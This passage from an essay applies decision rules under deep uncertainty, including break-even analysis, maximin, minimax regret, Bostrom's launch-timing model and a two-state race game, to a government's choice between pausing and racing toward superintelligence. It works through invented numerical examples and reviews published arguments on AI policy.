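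People who disagree about values will have different break-even points. Someone who cares a great deal about future generations might put the loss from a catastrophe at 10,000 units, which lowers the break-even point to a risk reduction of 0.02 percentage points. Assuming a larger loss settles the choice only for people who already agree that a pause would reduce the risk. If the estimated reduction ranges from −1 to 10 percentage points, pausing could be anywhere from 102 units worse to 998 units better than racing.

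Sunstein recommends break-even analysis for what he calls bounded uncertainty, in which people know the range of possible outcomes but nothing about the probabilities within it. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, a regulator should adopt it. By the same reasoning, a regulator shouldn't ban a use of AI that costs $500 million and brings benefits of $600 million to $500 billion. The method fails when the costs and the benefits could each be anything from zero to $900 billion or more, and Sunstein notes that the harms of a new technology might include human extinction.

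The government could treat every possibility as equally likely, which philosophers call the principle of insufficient reason. Sunstein considers this arbitrary, and the example shows how the decision can depend on the way the cases are divided. If the government gives equal weight to a reduction of 10 points and an increase of 1, the average reduction is 4.5 points, so it should pause. But an analyst could divide the bad case into three, in which the rival races openly, races in secret, or steals the paused models. Each raises the risk by 1 point. With four equally likely cases, the average reduction is only 1.75 points, so the government should race, even though it has no new information.

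### Choosing the least bad worst case

The *maximin* rule, which uses no probabilities, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein illustrates it with an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A will either earn you $100 or get you shot, and option B will either earn you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the probabilities, B seems the sensible choice.

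The philosopher John Rawls defended maximin only when the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares very little about gains above what the cautious option guarantees, and finds the worst outcomes of the other options hard to accept. Gardiner used these conditions to defend precautions against climate change and genetically modified crops, adding that the feared outcome must be realistic. Sunstein thinks the crop example has aged badly, and he takes this as a warning about applying such arguments to particular technologies.

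The condition about gains is the hardest to meet for AI. Sunstein points out that if a government eliminated AI's worst cases, people would also lose enormous gains in health, safety and wealth. Where the condition does hold, maximin risks being trivial, since anyone would pay $1 to remove a possible catastrophe. A society that followed maximin without the condition could spend everything on preventing catastrophes of unknown probability and have nothing left to address a serious hazard with a 90% chance of occurring.

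Economists also object that maximin assumes unlimited risk aversion. Sunstein replies that this objection relies on probabilities, which people facing Knightian uncertainty don't have. He accepts the objection when people know a range of probabilities, because following maximin would then mean spending heavily to eliminate a terrible outcome even if they knew its probability was below 0.05%.

Sunstein suggests asking how much worse the worst case is under one option than under the other, and how much people would lose by avoiding it. Suppose one option yields between −5 and 10 and another yields between −6 and 15. Under maximin, one would choose the first because its worst case is better, but that makes sense only if the difference between −5 and −6 matters a great deal, such as the difference between life and death. When no simple rule is defensible and waiting to learn more would be imprudent,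 he thinks strong protection against a possible catastrophe is reasonable, even if it leads to too many precautions.

That advice assumes that people know which option is the precaution. But if either option could end in a catastrophe that kills everyone, their worst cases are equally bad, as in the earlier comparison, and maximin does not favor either. If what is lost by pausing is also counted, the worst-case losses are 100 for a race and 102 for a pause, so maximin favors the race only because a pause that failed to prevent the catastrophe would add 2 to the loss.

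Considering other worst cases doesn't help much, because both a race and a pause have them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race could provoke China into a preventive war, and that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator at home. But the philosopher Bostrom warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that the means of enforcing a pause could push the world toward totalitarianism. A supporter of a pause could respond that catastrophe after a pause is unrealistic and can be ignored, as Gardiner's extra condition allows. However, Sunstein notes that anyone who calls an outcome unrealistic has already judged it improbable.

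### Minimax regret

Another rule, usually credited to Savage, is based on *regret*, which is how much worse an option turns out than the one that would have been best in hindsight. Under *minimax regret*, people choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

| What would happen | Cost of racing | Cost of pausing | Regret from racing | Regret from pausing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe either way | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
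| Catastrophe only in a race | 100 | 2 | 98 | 0 |
| Catastrophe only after a pause | 0 | 102 | 0 | 102 |
| Catastrophe either way | 100 | 102 | 0 | 2 |

The largest regret is 98 for racing and 102 for pausing, so the rule narrowly favors racing. If the government leaves out the third row as too far-fetched, the largest regret from pausing falls to 2, and the rule strongly favors pausing. The rule doesn't weight cases by probability, so the choice depends on which cases the government considers credible enough to include.

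The government could also apply the rule to its advisers' range of −1 to 10 points. If the true reduction is 10 points, racing is 8 units worse than pausing. If it is −1, pausing is 3 units worse than racing. Racing has the larger possible regret, so the government should pause. With two options, this version of the rule always leads to the same choice as acting on the middle of the range, here 4.5 points. The rule uses no probabilities, but the result is the same as if both ends of the range were equally likely. An adviser who extended the lower end to −7 would move the middle to 1.5 points and reverse the choice, even if everyone else found −7 absurd.

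Following such a rule doesn't prove that a government has credences. Sunstein points out that one could infer probabilities even from the choices of his two Labradors. But a government that has to explain its choice should work out which probabilities would justify it.

### When two estimates rank the options differently

Other rules work with a set of probability functions. Suppose the government takes two advisers equally seriously. The first expects rivals to join a pause. The second thinks AI is more dangerous than the first does, whether the government pauses or races, and expects a less careful rival to take the lead during a pause.

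| Adviser | Risk in a race | Risk after a pause | Expected cost of racing | Expected cost of pausing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects rivals to stop | 12% | 2% | 12 | 4 |
| Expects rivals to continue | 20% | 21% | 20 | 23 |

If the government may prefer an option only when every probability function in the set favors it, it has no preference here and may choose either. This respects the disagreement but gives no guidance. The cautious rule that escapes Elga's argument favors racing, because the worst expected cost is 20 for racing and 23 for pausing. Minimax regret favors pausing, because the largest regret is 8 for racing and 3 for pausing. Averaging the two estimates also favors pausing, with an expected cost of 16 for racing and 13.5 for pausing.

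Under the cautious rule, the more pessimistic adviser has in effect made the decision alone. If she had said 4% and 5% instead of 20% and 21%, she would still have believed that a pause adds one percentage point to the risk. But the worst expected costs would have been 12 for racing and 7 for pausing, and the rule would have selected a pause. Minimax regret avoids this because it uses only the differences in expected cost between options.

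However, adding an option that nobody chooses can change the result of minimax regret. Suppose the government could also race while spending heavily on defenses against a rival's AI, with an expected cost of 16 by one adviser's figures and 14 by the other's. The largest regret is now 8 for racing, 9 for pausing and 12 for the new option, so the government would switch from pausing to racing.

These rules also treat compromises differently. A partial slowdown might have an expected loss of 9 by one adviser's figures and 21.5 by the other's, between those of racing and pausing in both cases. Neither racing nor pausing beats it on both estimates, so a rule that requires unanimity permits it. Levi's rule permits an option only if it is best under at least one probability function in the set, and no weighting of the two estimates makes the slowdown best. A government following his rule would therefore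 have to choose either a race or a full pause.

People also reason from a limit on acceptable risk. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues write that "A 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable", and that societies take strict measures against far less likely and less deadly accidents, such as those in the nuclear industry. Both advisers in the table put the risk of a race above 10%, but the one who expects rivals to continue also puts the risk of a pause above 10%. A limit can therefore show that racing is unacceptable without showing that pausing is any better. Scher and colleagues also need to claim that a halt would reduce the risk, and they think it would do so only if it covered every country.

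### Bostrom's model of when to launch

Bostrom uses explicit numbers. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, because everyone alive today will die of something without much better medicine. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, he assumes that people would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone, launching it now rather than never increases life expectancy when

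(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97%, but that limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33% (1 − 40/60).

A government can also wait for safety research to reduce the risk, although people will die of other causes in the meantime. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, the risk falls by the same percentage every year. His formula gives these waiting times:

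| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk of 5% | Starting risk of 20% | Starting risk of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting lowers the risk by 2 points. But about 2.5% of people die in that year, and 80% of them would have survived an immediate launch, so waiting also means that about 2% of people die who would otherwise have lived. The two effects nearly balance, so the best wait is short. At a starting risk of 50%, the first year of waiting lowers the risk by 5 points, while only about 1.25% of people die who would have survived an immediate launch. There is little reason to wait if research makes almost no progress, and no need for a long wait if it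 progresses very quickly.

In Bostrom's extensions of the model, giving less weight to the distant future generally lengthens the wait, while a large improvement in the quality of life shortens it. In a more detailed version, safety research speeds up once researchers have a finished system to study. Bostrom sums up the results as "swift to harbor, slow to berth": many settings therefore favor a pause of months or a few years at that stage, and some also favor moving faster beforehand.

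The results depend on whose interests count. Bostrom considers only people alive today. Among them, the old and sick gain most from an early launch, while the young and healthy have time to wait. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls this focus very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier work stressed the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Bostrom's model treats a 20% chance that everyone dies as equal to a certainty that 20% of people die. The two are equal for the average life expectancy of people alive now, but only the first could end humanity. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* sets out to refute the belief that this difference has extraordinary moral weight. Someone who holds that belief will wait much longer than Bostrom's table suggests, as long as waiting reduces the risk.

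In a note to his online post of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and says other important factors would affect the best timing. In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, a critic complained that it should have stated its main assumptions more prominently. Someone replied by pointing out that the restriction to existing people is in the subtitle, and argued that governments usually consider even fewer interests than the paper does.

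For a government choosing between a pause and a race, a more serious limitation is that the risk in these models always falls during a wait. People who fear a less careful rival deny this. Bostrom acknowledges the problem outside the models, listing many ways a pause could backfire, such as moving research to less scrupulous developers or letting computing power accumulate so that progress is explosive when the pause ends. He concludes that the models don't support any particular policy by themselves.

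The version with safety tests also depends on a choice of prior. Bostrom supposes that the developer doesn't know the starting risk and considers 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% and 99% equally likely, which again relies on the principle of insufficient reason. These values average 50%. A developer who listed more values near 1% would start with a lower average and generally launch sooner.

### A game between two states

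Bostrom's formula doesn't include a rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race toward superintelligence or pause. If the winner keeps control of its system, it gets 1 and the loser gets between 0 and 1, depending on how much the winner gains over it. If the winner loses control, both states suffer a harm of size C. A winner that raced loses control 15% of the time, while a winner that paused never does. Racing also improves a state's odds of winning. If two equally capable states both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning, but if only one pauses, the other's chance rises to 82% in one of the paper's cases.

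In that case the winner takes everything and the states are fairly sure of what it takes to build superintelligence. The formulas then give two thresholds for C, the ratio of how bad a catastrophe is to how good a safe win is. If C is at least 1.6, neither state gains by breaking a mutual pause. If it is at least 8.9, a state does better to pause even while its rival races. Between these values, each state wants to pause if the other will, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other. When one state is well ahead, the leader may pause while the other still races to catch up.

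The next table applies the formulas to equally capable states and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumptions | Lowest C at which a mutual pause is stable | Lowest C at which a state pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Original case | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The winner's advantage is 30% smaller | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Twice as much technological uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Racing carries a 5% risk | 2.9 | 5.2 |
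| Racing carries a 30% risk | 0.6 | 21 |

In the last row, a more dangerous race makes a lone pause less attractive. This is because a state that takes more risk in this model also moves faster, so a rival that pauses is more likely to lose.

Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject that evidence. But the argument against a moratorium also depends on numbers. Someone who says that racing is always in a state's interest must believe that C is below the relevant threshold. In the original case, a state that regards extinction as more than 8.9 times as bad as winning is good would disagree. *The Selfish Moratorium*, by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, explains that the model shows only that a pause isn't necessarily against a state's interest, and that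 it doesn't predict a pause.

In the model's original case, the total risk of catastrophe is 15% if both states race and zero if both pause. If only one pauses, the risk is 82% × 15%, or about 12.3%, so pausing alone lowers it by 2.7 points. This reduction is just above the break-even point in the invented example. However, the calculation assumes that the rival is no more reckless than the state that pauses. If the rival had a 30% chance of losing control and the same chances of winning, a pause by the more careful state alone would raise the risk from 22.5% to 24.5%.

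Roussel and colleagues discuss several other simplifications. There are only two states, each chooses only once, and the race stops as soon as one succeeds. They expect adding more states to narrow the conditions under which a pause is stable. They also treat C as a fact known to both states, although governments act on their own beliefs about it.

### Conclusions that survive different inputs

The required waiting times and values of C vary greatly with the assumptions, so a government cannot use either model to decide how long to pause or whether to pause alone. But in every row of the table for two states, a mutual pause becomes attractive at a lower C than a lone pause does. Scher and colleagues, who favor a halt that could last decades, think a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Bostrom, who is much more willing to accept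 risk, also thinks research might move elsewhere. People who disagree about the danger can therefore agree that a pause does more good if rivals join it and can check that everyone is complying.

The argument for a short pause once a powerful system exists is less secure. It holds for many of the starting risks and rates of progress that Bostrom considers, but it assumes that researchers learn much more from the finished system than from its predecessors. It also assumes that the developer can hold the system back without a rival overtaking it. Bostrom notes that the leading developer is currently no more than a few months ahead, and that nobody can be sure who is leading.

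### Robust decision making

Some planners try to find policies that work across many futures instead of the best policy for one forecast. Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed *robust decision making* for this purpose. Analysts model a proposed policy under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. They look for what the failures have in common, change the policy to prevent them, and run the model again. Water agencies in the western United States have used the method to plan for droughts whose probability is in dispute. Kay and King's reference narrative has a similar aim, but robust decision making gives analysts a systematic way to find a plan's weaknesses.

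Suppose analysts test a pause whose drawbacks are as bad as 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 points of risk, and which changes the risk itself by any whole number of points from an increase of 1 to a reduction of 10. Of the 60 combinations, pausing is better in 35, racing is better in 20, and five are ties. Concluding that pausing has a 58% chance of being the right choice assumes, without justification, that the combinations are equally likely. If the analysts also included risk increases of up to 10 points, there would be 105 combinations, and pausing would be better in the same 35, a third of the total.

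The method is more useful for improving the pause. If most failures happen when rivals keep going, the government could announce a pause that ends early unless inspectors confirm that rivals have stopped. In the bad case, a full pause is 3 units worse than racing. If the government ends the pause after a quarter of the planned time, and a quarter of the harm has been done by then, the loss is 0.75 units. In the good case, the pause continues and is still 8 units better than racing.

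The full pause is justified only if the chance that rivals will stop is at least 27%, since 3/(3 + 8) is about 0.27. The conditional pause requires a chance of only about 9%, or 0.75/(0.75 + 8). The government still has to judge whether the chance is above 9%, but its advisers are more likely to agree on that than on whether it is above 27%. They must also judge which failures to include in the model. If they never consider that a rival might deceive the inspectors, the conditional pause will look safer than it is.

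### "Radical optionality"

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) applies similar reasoning to AI regulation. It recommends that governments avoid heavy regulation for now while spending lavishly on the ability to act later. Governments would protect whistleblowers, test models themselves, hire many more experts, help companies guard against theft and require them to report on their most capable models. They could also write rules that take effect only after a specified warning sign. Winter and Bullock argue that this preparation takes years, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious will act too late.

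They present this as a strategy for a broad range of futures that doesn't rely on "highly uncertain predictions" about when and how transformative AI will arrive. Transformative AI here means AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The invented example shows why such a strategy can work with less precise probabilities. Suppose the government can give up 0.1 units to find out, before choosing, whether rivals would join a pause. If they would, it pauses and is 8 units better off than if it had raced. Otherwise, it races. Without this information, it must choose between racing and a full pause that might be worth 8 or −3.

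| Chance that rivals would join | Best expected gain over racing, without the information | Expected gain with it | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 6.9 | 7.2 | 0.3 |

Finding out whether rivals would join a pause is worth more than 0.1 as long as the chance that they would is between about 1% and 97%. Advisers whose estimates differ widely within that range can therefore all support finding out, even at a loss of 0.1. The same reasoning supports research on how to inspect data centers and tests of whether developers can control their models.

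But the calculation uses a probability, even if almost any will do, and Winter and Bullock use probabilities too. They assume a real possibility that transformative AI will arrive within ten years. They also argue that even if there is a 95% chance that money spent on preparation is wasted, a 5% chance of some benefit would justify it "a thousand times over in expectation". This expected value calculation works only if the possible benefit is large and the possible harm is small. They consider the objection that officials with new powers may regulate too much, but judge their proposals unlikely to lead to serious abuse.

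They make a further judgment when they reject a moratorium. They admit that nobody can determine scientifically whether the benefits of transformative AI outweigh its risks, so they rely on a rule of thumb that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. This rule puts AI in the reference class of new technologies, which someone who compares AI with a rival species will reject. They also predict that a treaty banning frontier development has no realistic chance in the near future. Their advice to let development continue in the meantime depends on these claims, but much of their other advice doesn't, and they say that people who want stricter rules should support that advice too.

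Keeping options open is also difficult because conditions can change while the government prepares. If the risk of catastrophe rises by more than about 1.4 points while it waits for an answer, the added risk outweighs the value of the information in the 50% row. Delay can also make a pause impossible. Scher and colleagues warn that inspections may become unworkable as AI hardware spreads and as AI speeds up its own development. Bostrom has the opposite worry, that a brief moratorium could become a permanent ban. A government that wants to preserve its options must judge which outcome is more likely and how soon it might happen.
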